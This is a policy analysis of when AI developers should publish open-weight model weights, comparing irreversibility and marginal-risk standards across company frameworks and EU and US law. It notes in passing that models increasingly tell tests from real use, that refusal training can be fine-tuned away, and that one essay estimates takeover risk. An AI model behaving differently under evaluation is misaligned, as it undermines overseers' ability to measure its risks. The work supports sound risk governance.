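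Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected two of its claims as he understood them: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

The claim about defenders has some support in hacking. Hugging Face's staff could use GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack after closed models had refused, and companies can search their own software for flaws before attackers do. But attackers can use the same model on the many systems that lack the latest security fixes. Biology looks worse for defenders. Amodei gives the example of a future model that could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even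 in the best case. Because the balance can differ between fields, results from hacking can't establish a general rule.

He wanted the question of whether open models pose more risk to be settled by tests "rather than be decided in advance". The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, and he welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's cooperation. This is a serious difficulty, because Chinese companies developed two of the three models discussed here. A rule that applied only to American developers would have covered Inkling, the least capable of the three, but not the other two.

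Critics think such rules would shut out open models without formally banning them. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, calls Anthropic's strategy regulatory capture. As Fortune (2026) summarises the charge, Anthropic uses fear of AI to promote strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's position defensible in principle, but has a reservation about what it means coming from a well-capitalised company.

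Testing could amount to a ban if it cost more than most developers can pay or delayed releases for too long. Exempting less capable models would remove much of the cost problem. UK AISI and CAISI produced useful first results on Kimi K3 in only a week, which suggests that a limited test need not delay a release for long.

It is harder to decide what should happen when a model fails a test. Suppose an open-weight model and a closed model show the same dangerous ability. The closed model's developer may get permission to launch by adding filters, monitoring and account checks. The open-weight developer can't rely on any of these, so the same test might stop its release. Amodei does not set a pass mark in his post or say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. The critics would be right about capable models if regulators demanded proof of safety or safeguards that no downloader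 could remove. They would be wrong if regulators only required developers to run the tests and publish the results, but then the tests might not prevent any release.

### What each standard would have required

For Inkling, the irreversibility standard would have required Thinking Machines to train the model in biology and hacking before 15 July, as well as removing its refusals. The company sells customisation, so it was well placed to do this at several cost levels. The marginal-risk standard required only that the company compare Inkling with the best published open-weight models and consider who would find it easier to use than those. The company did both, so its decision was sound by that standard if "in line with" meant no better than the best of them.

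Kimi K3 needed much more testing than Moonshot had published before the release. Under the irreversibility standard, Moonshot should have tested modified versions in both hacking and biology, and used the results to decide whether to release the weights. The findings of 23 July would have been a reason to continue testing, because the model had completed a whole simulated attack, which UK AISI and CAISI had previously seen only closed models do.

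Under a marginal risk standard, Moonshot would have had to compare Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and explain why gains of 8 percentage points on ExploitBench and six steps in the network attack were acceptable. Moonshot could have argued that few people have the 64 or more specialised processors it recommends for running the model, and that many who have them could attack in other ways. It could also have pointed to the flaws that defenders would find with the model. These arguments are reasonable, but someone would have had to estimate how much harm the added attacks would cause and how much the added defence would prevent.

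The irreversibility standard supports Z.AI's decision to delay GLM-5.3's release, but not its choice of a fixed two-week delay. Further training had just more than doubled its model's score on ExploitBench, so Z.AI had unusually good reason to find out what still more training could do. It should have trained a private copy specifically for exploitation and waited for the results, however long that took.

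The release would also have been hard to justify under the marginal-risk standard. Kimi K3 had been public for less than three weeks when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 is also much smaller, with about 750 billion parameters against Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, so more people can run it, although Cornelißen says it needs at least 217 gigabytes. To justify the release by marginal risk, a developer would have needed evidence that defenders would gain more than attackers, or that another company was about to publish an equally capable model.

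## What company policies and laws require

Thinking Machines, Moonshot and Z.AI largely chose for themselves how to judge those releases. Many other developers have published their rules in advance in documents called safety frameworks, which the EU and several US states now expect from the largest companies. Hardly any of these frameworks state a general principle for publishing weights, so readers have to infer the standard from details such as what a developer compares its model with and how rigorously it promises to test.

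### Meta's change of test

Meta has long published model weights, so the wording of its policy matters more than most. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in February 2025, set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a specific way someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues read the framework to mean that a model reached the highest threshold only if the scenario would not happen without "this particular model".

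Meta's old test counted a model only if it was essential to an attack. If two companies each published a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, neither model would count, because an attacker could use the other. The test was even laxer than the marginal-risk standard. A model that doubled an attacker's chance of success would add a great deal of risk, but Meta's test would not count it if the attack was possible without it.

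Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced that policy in April 2026. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. Both models in the example would meet this test. The old phrase now appears only in part of the definition of Critical, the highest risk level.

Meta widened the test but made the consequences of a High or Critical rating less strict. Under the 2025 policy, High meant "Do not release" and Critical meant "Stop". They now mean "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may proceed once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

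Meta's safeguard rule for models rated High is workable for closed models, but for open weights it is either very strict or ineffective, depending on how it is read. Meta says safeguards must withstand realistic attackers, and for open weights it assumes those attackers can continue the model's training. No refusal training has withstood that for long, so a strict reading rules out publishing almost any model rated High. But Meta's example of an acceptable safeguard in biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% under common adversarial attacks. Meeting those thresholds provides little protection if an attacker can train the refusals away.

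Meta's baseline is also unclear. Its policy covers a catastrophe only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. The hacking scenarios likewise compare an attack's cost and speed with a world that has no frontier AI. But Meta defines an uplift study as one whose control group may use "existing AI models". A new model might show almost no uplift over an existing model such as Kimi K3 but a lot over a web search, and Meta does not say which result would decide the rating.

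The policy is much clearer about elicitation, where it follows the irreversibility standard. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights or offering the model through a service that lets customers fine-tune it, the company will first train the model in the dangerous field to try to find the upper limit of its abilities. For tasks the model does by itself, testers give it a large token budget, enough for performance to level off or for the model to fill its context window. They also check records of failed attempts for mistakes an attacker could easily fix.

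In Meta's hacking tests, for example, a model is rated moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of the simple exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each exercise. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated High, and Meta will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. The High rating is confirmed if the model completes a realistic attack on a company network without setting off an alarm at least once in ten attempts. Kimi K3's one success in AISI's simulated attack would not settle its rating under this rule, because that test had no penalty for setting off alarms.

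Meta said in April that its standards apply to both open and closed frontier models, so the level of danger it accepts under these thresholds is the same however it releases a model. Irreversibility does affect how rigorously the company tests a model.

Meta may have replaced the policy before its most important use so far. On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the release thresholds of a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a new name which suggests that the April text may no longer be in force. Meta put detailed results in the model card but described the full evaluation report as "available soon", so outsiders could not check that report before the release.

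### Clauses about other companies' models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide how much protection it needs. It rates a model High in biology if the model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays at 2021 even when competitors publish stronger models.

A separate section, headed "Marginal risk", does look at competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself. It sets four conditions:

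- OpenAI has to judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It has to acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its own safeguards have to remain more protective than the other developer's.
- It has to share information that supports this claim.

The clause is a poor justification for publishing weights because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective. If a competitor has published a dangerous open-weight model, refusals would not keep an OpenAI open-weight model more protective for long, because attackers can remove them from both models. OpenAI could meet the requirement with a closed service, or perhaps by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data. It did not need the clause for gpt-oss, which it had rated below High.

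In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI wrote that its earlier Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The condition became much easier to meet in October 2024, when Anthropic required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic argued that lowering its own protections would then add only a "small" risk, and promised to press for US regulation.

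Williams and colleagues found that three other companies mention comparable baselines but use them for different purposes. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy applies its baseline to protection against theft. The company may adjust the security around a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Microsoft measures the "marginal capability uplift" a model gives over other tools, including existing open-weight models. Amazon looks for "uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other models.

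Microsoft's wording can affect a release more than OpenAI's, because Microsoft compares the model with existing ones as part of rating it, whereas OpenAI rates the model first and then considers what competitors have done. Under a rule like Microsoft's, a model that matched GLM-5.3 might show no uplift and so never be rated dangerous, which makes risk creep possible.

These companies and Meta made up the six that Williams and colleagues counted among thirteen published frameworks in October 2025. Two of the six have since made substantial changes. Meta dropped "uniquely enable" as its main test. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate the measures it will take whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The policy no longer depends on finding one careless competitor, but its more ambitious measures now depend on what other companies do. Just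 before the count, Google DeepMind had removed a sentence that made its adoption of safety protocols depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

### A framework written for open weights

Meta, OpenAI and the other companies wrote general policies that also cover open-weight models. Tse and colleagues instead started from a general framework for frontier models and asked which of its measures stop working once the weights are public. These measures, such as identity checks on users, depend on the developer controlling access to the model.

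The framework judges a planned release along four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment (E)** covers where and under what oversight people will run the model.
- **Threat source (T)** covers who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to organisations with resources like the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability (C)** covers what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights by fine-tuning.
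- **Societal resilience (R)** covers how well society can resist and recover, for example through software patching and the screening of DNA orders.

A release crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Publishing weights raises E and T even if C stays the same, because the model runs where nobody oversees it and every kind of attacker gets access at once. Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability tolerable in a closed model can be too dangerous in an open one, so they set lower thresholds for open weights. Meta does not set lower thresholds for them.

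Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the limit for open weights should be than the limit for closed models. If a developer adds protections to a closed model once it completes half of a set of dangerous tasks, the limit for open weights could be 45% or 10% under their framework. The framework also doesn't specify a scale for any of its four dimensions, so two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. On the resilience dimension, Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, but a developer can't publish weights only to the resilient societies.

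Under the framework, developers should analyze both worst-case and marginal risk before release. For the worst case, they should simulate attacks that alter the model, give auditors full access to the weights, and test the safeguards against changes such as fine-tuning, merging and compression. They should treat capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary. For marginal risk, they should compare the model with existing tools and with closed models.

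Developers also have to retest the affected parts after any material change, and Tse and colleagues count a change in the form of release as one. A developer that tested a model for API use therefore cannot rely on those results alone when it decides to publish the weights, because the tests would have assumed attackers who could only send prompts.

The results put a model in one of three zones. The developer may release a green model's weights in full if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and the modified versions people are likely to make. A yellow model calls for restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or through an API while the developer evaluates a release of the weights. Tse and colleagues cite the delayed release of GLM-5.3's weights as an example. If a model is red, the developer suspends the release. A published model can also become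 red later, when someone finds a new way to use it. The developer can then only ask hosting platforms, defenders and other outsiders for help.

### Lighter tests behind the frontier

Tse and colleagues base their testing tiers on marginal risk, so their framework allows simplified tests for models well behind the best closed ones. This fits badly with their argument from irreversibility, because nobody can correct a mistake after release, whichever tier the model is in.

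The irreversibility standard allows lighter testing where danger is very unlikely. But trailing the best closed model is good evidence that an open-weight model is safe only if the best closed model is not far beyond the danger level. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 50 on some scale. If the best closed model scores 40, an open-weight model at 20 is probably harmless. Once the best closed model reaches 90, an open-weight model at 70 is well past the danger level, even though it is still 20 points behind.

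Developers also have to know how capable a model is before they can assign it to a tier. A simplified test of GLM-5.2 could have placed it well behind the frontier and missed most of the hacking ability that Z.AI soon added through further training. Z.AI would then have been exempt from the fuller test that could have shown the tier was wrong.

The framework limits the problem by covering only models that approach or match the frontier in dangerous fields. Models far behind may fall outside it altogether, which makes the initial classification even more important. A better rule would require a cheap round of fine-tuning and tool use for every capable model, and allow simplified tests only if the model then remained clearly below the yellow zone.

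### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that developers open a model in proportion to its demonstrated safety. Full open access may remain appropriate for most systems. For a model that exceeds safety thresholds but has clear scientific value, the report suggests two intermediate forms of release.

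In a verified-access programme, only credentialed researchers may download the weights. Özcan and colleagues compare this to the UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to health data under security rules. In a sandbox, researchers use the model on a protected system and never receive the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

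A sandbox is much easier to reverse than a verified-access programme because its operator can shut it down. Verified access relies on every recipient to keep the weights secret, and one leak turns it into an open release. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A developer should therefore test a model almost as thoroughly before verified access as before full publication, unless it has good reason to trust the recipients' security.

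Özcan and colleagues ask for credible evidence that developers can effectively mitigate the risks, rather than proof of safety. Tests cannot provide such proof, so a literal demand for "demonstrated safety" would keep every capable model in the lower tiers. They want AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and testing methods. They object to leaving this to each company because one developer can release, with minimal testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

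### The European Union

The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

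Above that line, developers of open-weight and closed models have the same basic duties. They must evaluate their models (including by adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. The Act does not require extra tests before a developer publishes weights, nor does it exempt a release because similar models exist.

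The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

Signatories of the Code promise to elicit a model's capabilities with state-of-the-art methods that keep the risk of underestimating them low, including fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing power at the time of use. Testers must match what realistic misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. For an open-weight model, this implies testing modified versions, because misusers can modify it. The Code also requires safeguards to withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. These requirements are therefore harder to meet for open-weight models, even without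 a separate rule for them.

The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the developer may not need outside evaluators. A developer must have assessed the reference model's risks and found them acceptable, and the signatory must know that model well enough to make the comparison. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks and have no known differences that could be expected to increase the risk.

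This resembles the railway rule GAMAB but avoids that rule's main weakness when applied to AI. A competitor's model does not become a valid reference merely because it is public. A closed model should not serve as the reference for an open one either, because the way a developer distributes a model can itself increase risk. But light benchmarks are a weak test of what fine-tuning could add to each model.

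The Code uses a different baseline for protection against theft. A model is exempt from the security measures if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This baseline includes existing AI models and rises as stronger ones are released, so each strong open-weight release reduces the number of models that developers must guard. Stealing a weaker model gives a thief little that a free download would not, so the exemption makes sense for a model that is worse in every dangerous field, though it makes less sense for one that is worse in general but better at biology.

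The exemption contains no provision allowing developers to publish a model because a stronger one is already public. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU rules let companies use competitors' models as a baseline for safety measures as well.

### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a summary of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. The law counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, so these duties cover open weights.

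California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If Meta promises to train a model in biology before publishing its weights and then skips the training, the state can penalise it. But Meta can change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also does not set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold the weights.

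SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets a pre-AI baseline for information. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form in a public source other than an AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss its model's help with a weapon by pointing out that another model, such as Kimi K3, gives the same help. The law uses this baseline to define which risks developers have to report on, not to decide which models they may release.

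New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule could have stopped a release of weights, but Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature dropped it from the final law.

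Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could check whether a company ran the tests it had promised. Neither state requires worst-case elicitation for open-weight models or specifies which models developers should use for comparison.

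No federal law sets a standard for publishing weights either, though the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would come close. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, with tests at least as strong as the jailbreaking methods expected in practice. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in January 2027 unless it is enacted first.

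### The rules compared

Company policies and laws differ in the baseline they set for marginal risk, the capability elicitation they require in testing, and how they treat irreversibility. These vary independently, so a rule can be strict about one and not address another.

| Rule | Baseline | Elicitation required | Treatment of irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | No general-purpose AI for which dangers count; existing AI models in uplift studies | Training in the dangerous field before publishing weights | Harder tests, same thresholds |
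| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools of 2021 for the biology rating; competitors' models for adjusting safeguards | Best available tools, on a version that rarely refuses | No lower threshold for open weights |
| Tse and colleagues, November 2026 | Existing tools and closed models | Adversarial fine-tuning, but simplified tests well behind the frontier | Lower thresholds, staged release |
| EU Code of Practice | Models already judged acceptable; open-weight models for protection against theft | State of the art, matched to realistic misusers | Safeguards must suit the form of release |
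| California SB 53 | Public sources other than AI models, for information | Developer's own choice, which it must disclose | No separate rule |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | None prescribed for releases | Developer's own choice; audits in Illinois from 2028 | No separate rule |

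## When the two standards disagree

Companies and lawmakers can combine the two standards because irreversibility bears on how much evidence a developer should gather before deciding, while marginal risk concerns which harm it should count when it decides. OpenAI used both for gpt-oss. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, wrote that they put more emphasis on added harm than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights.

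The standards conflict when a model may be dangerous but similar models are already public. The worked example about waiting can show how large the conflict is.

### The share of harm a release adds

In that example, publishing a dangerous model caused a loss of 500, all of which counted against the release. Let m be the share of that harm that would happen only because of this release. If m is 1, none of the harm would happen without the release. If m is 0.1, people would do nine-tenths of it anyway with other models.

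The other figures stay the same, with a 10% chance of danger and benefits of 10 in the first period and 90 in the second:

publish now = 100 − 0.1 × 500m

wait and learn = 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × max(0, 90 − 500m)

The last term covers the case where a developer waits and learns that its model is dangerous. The developer still publishes the model if the remaining benefit of 90 exceeds the added harm.

| m | Publish now | Wait and learn | Option value |
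|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 85 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 91 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 81 | 6 |
| 0.38 | 81 | 81 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 81 | 21 |
| 1 | 50 | 81 | 41 |

At m = 0.1, a dangerous model adds a loss of only 50, so the developer would publish it even with proof of the danger. Waiting for that proof would only lose the first period's benefit of 10. When m is between 0.18 and 0.38, learning whether the model is dangerous could change the decision, but waiting to find out loses more than it saves. Waiting is better only when m is above 0.38.

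The same share affects how much a developer should spend on tests. In the earlier testing example, a test that caught 90% of dangers instead of 50% was worth 16 more for an open-weight model. If only a share m of the harm counts, the better test is worth 20m − 4, or nothing if m is below 0.2. A developer should pay 10 for it only if m is above 0.7.

### Doubt about the baseline

These results assume that the developer knows m. Suppose instead that m is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, because nobody has properly tested the models already in circulation. Publishing now is worth 100 − 0.1 × 500 × 0.5 = 75, and waiting to learn whether the model is dangerous is worth 81. If the developer also learns m while it waits, waiting is worth 83, because the developer can still publish a dangerous model that adds little harm.

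A developer that assumed m was 0.1 would have published at once. Doubt about the baseline therefore restores the case for caution, but only if the doubt is large enough. If waiting reveals both facts, waiting is better only when the chance that m is 0.9 exceeds about 28%. If that chance is 10%, publishing now is worth 91 and waiting is worth 84.6.

Checking the baseline early also helps. If the developer learned m before deciding whether to wait, it would publish at once when m was 0.1, for a value of 95, and wait when m was 0.9, for a value of 81. The average is 88, which is 5 more than if it learned m during the wait.

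### Four kinds of release

| Release | Irreversibility standard | Marginal-risk standard |
|---|---|---|
| Well behind existing open-weight models | Short test of a modified version | Publish |
| Ahead of every open-weight model, behind closed ones | Full worst-case test and staged release | Depends on the baseline |
| First model with a new dangerous capability | Full worst-case test; wait while in doubt | Withhold if the added harm outweighs the benefits |
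| Twentieth near-copy of a risky model | Full worst-case test, if read literally | Publish |

The two standards nearly agree when a model is well behind those already available, since attackers gain little from a worse model. But a model with lower test scores can still attract attackers because it is cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. For the price of one run with the better model, an attacker could make 38 with the weaker one. Testers should therefore compare models at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of attempts. Ease of use also matters, as Thinking Machines recognised with Inkling.

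In July 2026, Kimi K3 was ahead of open models but behind closed ones. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one attack it completed that it could break into small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack.

The model's marginal risk should be judged against GLM-5.2, since most attackers can't use a closed model's full capabilities. Delaying release is unusually useful for a model like this, because the developer can learn from months of experience with closed models of similar ability.

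AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues against a general policy of keeping open models behind the frontier, because businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential technology from a few companies whose models they can't inspect or adapt. This objection is much stronger against a permanent gap than against a delay of a few months.

When a model is the first with a new dangerous capability, no other model provides the same help, so m is close to 1 and both standards call for thorough tests. They can still lead to different decisions, because a large added harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

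*When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, tries to do this for models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world in which only closed models have this ability and their safeguards work well. Most of the estimate comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. An added chance of 0.1% a year would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so the estimate requires a higher chance or a deadlier disease. The essay puts the chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" and stresses how uncertain it is.

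The essay concludes that the benefits of publishing would probably outweigh the harm. Outside researchers could use the weights to study how to control far more powerful AI systems, and the essay puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. A reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large models. If so, the benefit is much more doubtful than the harm. The essay doesn't campaign for such releases, which it calls a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial body makes the decision.

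Suppose a developer plans to release a model nearly identical to nineteen already released. Read literally, the irreversibility standard requires a full test, because nobody can recall the new model after release. But when the marginal risk m is close to zero, proof of danger would not change the release decision, so the option-value argument gives no reason to run the test. More careful supporters of the irreversibility standard should agree with the marginal-risk standard here.

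Testing every copy would also be impractical. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Wei and colleagues spent $36 on improving one model's hacking. Even at that price, checking all the Qwen derivatives would cost about $5.8 million. Casper and colleagues see the computing cost of fine-tuning as a particular obstacle to testing thousands of models.

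The twentieth developer still has reasons to hesitate. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognises a risk, takes precautions and later weakens them can hardly claim in court that the harm was unforeseeable. And a government that can act against all twenty models should count the total harm they add.

### A comparison needs good tests too

Supporters of the irreversibility standard have a good reply to anyone who cites marginal risk as a reason to test less, which is that estimating the share m requires testing. A developer can't know that its model adds little risk until it has measured, with equal effort, what attackers could get out of that model and out of existing ones. In the example, a developer that believes m is 0.1 has to reduce the chance that m is really 0.9 to below about 28% before immediate release makes sense. Running a standard set of questions on the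 model as shipped usually won't achieve that.

The amount of testing needed depends on the gap between the models. A slightly better setup could reverse the order if the new model trails by 5 points, while even crude tests may be enough if it trails by 50. A 30-point gap can be misleading, since Z.AI gained 30 points on ExploitBench by further training GLM-5.2's base model.

The marginal-risk standard therefore reduces the harm a developer has to count, but it justifies lighter tests only when the developer already has good evidence about both models.

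### If others publish anyway

The best counterargument is that one developer's caution achieves little if its competitors release their models anyway. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had spent another six months on tests, attackers would have had those models instead.

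To express the argument through m, suppose people would do harm with a model at a steady rate for 24 months, and a competitor will publish a perfect substitute after t months. Then m = t/24, which is about 0.06 if the substitute arrives after six weeks and 0.25 if it arrives after six months. With the figures used here, waiting is better only if no substitute would appear for about nine months. Strong open-weight models came out much faster than that in 2026, so the argument is strong for many releases.

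The marginal-risk argument depends on a forecast about competitors, who may be making the same forecast about the developer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of this trap. Substitutes for a model are also rarely perfect.

More importantly, the reply is about withholding a model, and testing a model can be useful even if someone else will publish a similar model. If OpenAI finds that a model of a certain size can help a novice with a dangerous procedure, it can use the time before a competitor's release to warn the people who would have to stop an attack.

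Even firm supporters of openness accept the need for testing. AI Frontiers would, if necessary, require leading developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or UK AISI, and document their decision. The Alignment Forum essay, although it sees benefits in openness, calls it unacceptable for companies not to evaluate their models effectively for help with biological weapons.

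The remaining dispute is over what to do when a result is uncertain. AI Frontiers supports restrictions only where there is confident evidence of a risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. It points to other safeguards, such as banks blocking transactions and suppliers controlling the ingredients for weapons. Requiring confident evidence is sensible for a ban on a whole class of models but too demanding for a short delay of one model, because the option value of waiting comes from not yet knowing the risk. The article's claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is also out of date, since it predates Kimi K3 and the March 2026 trial of novices on biosecurity tasks.

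Thinking Machines observes that a model held back today can become less risky to release later. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, the first model's marginal risk, m, falls, and its developer can release it with little added harm.

### A combined procedure

A workable procedure that uses both standards has six steps:

1. **Set a ceiling.** Before comparing any models, fix the largest total increase in risk that is acceptable, measured from a dated baseline without current AI models. In their 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that companies or regulators must set a stable limit of this kind before they can use marginal risk safely.
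2. **Check the baseline.** Identify the most dangerous open-weight model that the attackers in question can actually run, and test it or find recent outside results. The developer's own earlier releases should not count. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to make each open release depend on a comparison with the last.
3. **Screen the new model.** Remove its refusals, give it tools, and fine-tune it briefly in each dangerous field. Do the same to the baseline model with the same budget.
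4. **Choose how hard to test.** Run a full worst-case test unless the model meets all the conditions below for a lighter one.
5. **Decide.** Weigh the benefits against the added harm, using an average over the plausible values of m and not just the most likely one. If the result depends on something the developer could soon learn, stage the release or wait. Withhold any model that would push total risk over the ceiling.
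6. **Review.** Test again if the model or the form of release changes. Tse and colleagues also recommend periodic reviews of whether the combined effect of many releases calls for a different threshold.

A developer may use lighter tests if all of these conditions hold:

- After the screening, the model trails the baseline model in every dangerous field by more than further training could plausibly add.
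- It is not much cheaper to run or easier to retrain, and it has no useful extra ability such as reading images.
- Someone other than its developer has recently tested a modified version of the baseline model and found its risk acceptable.
- The lighter test is good enough to detect the danger in question.

The conditions are stricter than the tiers that Concordia AI and Z.AI proposed, which depend on a model's distance from the best closed models. The conditions are closer to the EU's Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers should often use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, but developers don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

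The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus, the strongest, is safe, it can use that work for Sonnet, provided Sonnet has similar protections. If the weights were open, the company would have to show that Opus was safe after modification, because attackers could remove the protections from either model.

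The last condition is the hardest to apply. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) lists two unsolved problems that bear on it: how much information a test must provide to be suitable, and how to tell when a cheaper test is equally effective. Until researchers solve them, a developer could run both tests on older models to see whether the cheaper one misses dangers the expensive one finds.

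Near-copies of a risky model need a separate rule because they fail the condition that the baseline model's risk is acceptable. Their developers should only have to show that the model is a near-copy in ability, cost and ease of use. Regulators should then decide what to do about the whole group.

### Who checks the baseline

A developer that wants to publish has a reason to exaggerate what existing models can do, so someone else should check that baseline. Government institutes are the obvious candidates, but they may be too slow. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 19 days later, which made the official baseline out of date again.

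The joint assessment of Kimi K3 took only a week, but UK AISI and CAISI based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models. Politics can cause longer delays than testing. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a former leader of AI diplomacy at the US State Department recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leadership could not decide what to do. The United States, the United Kingdom and eight other governments already share evaluation methods, so they could divide up the models and publish results on a fixed schedule.

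UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the capabilities of the open-weight models it tested. A developer that used those scores as its baseline but tested its own model thoroughly would overestimate the added harm. That error favours caution about the new release but makes the models already in circulation look safer than they are. *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so the results for either the new model or the baseline could be wrong in a way that more testing doesn't reveal.

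Checking whether a model is a near-copy is also difficult. Tse and colleagues describe techniques for inferring which base model a variant came from, but people can defeat them with some effort. Lighter testing can reduce what outsiders see. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers don't have to publish summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". A developer that uses lighter tests should instead have to publish its reasons, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the exemption is justified.

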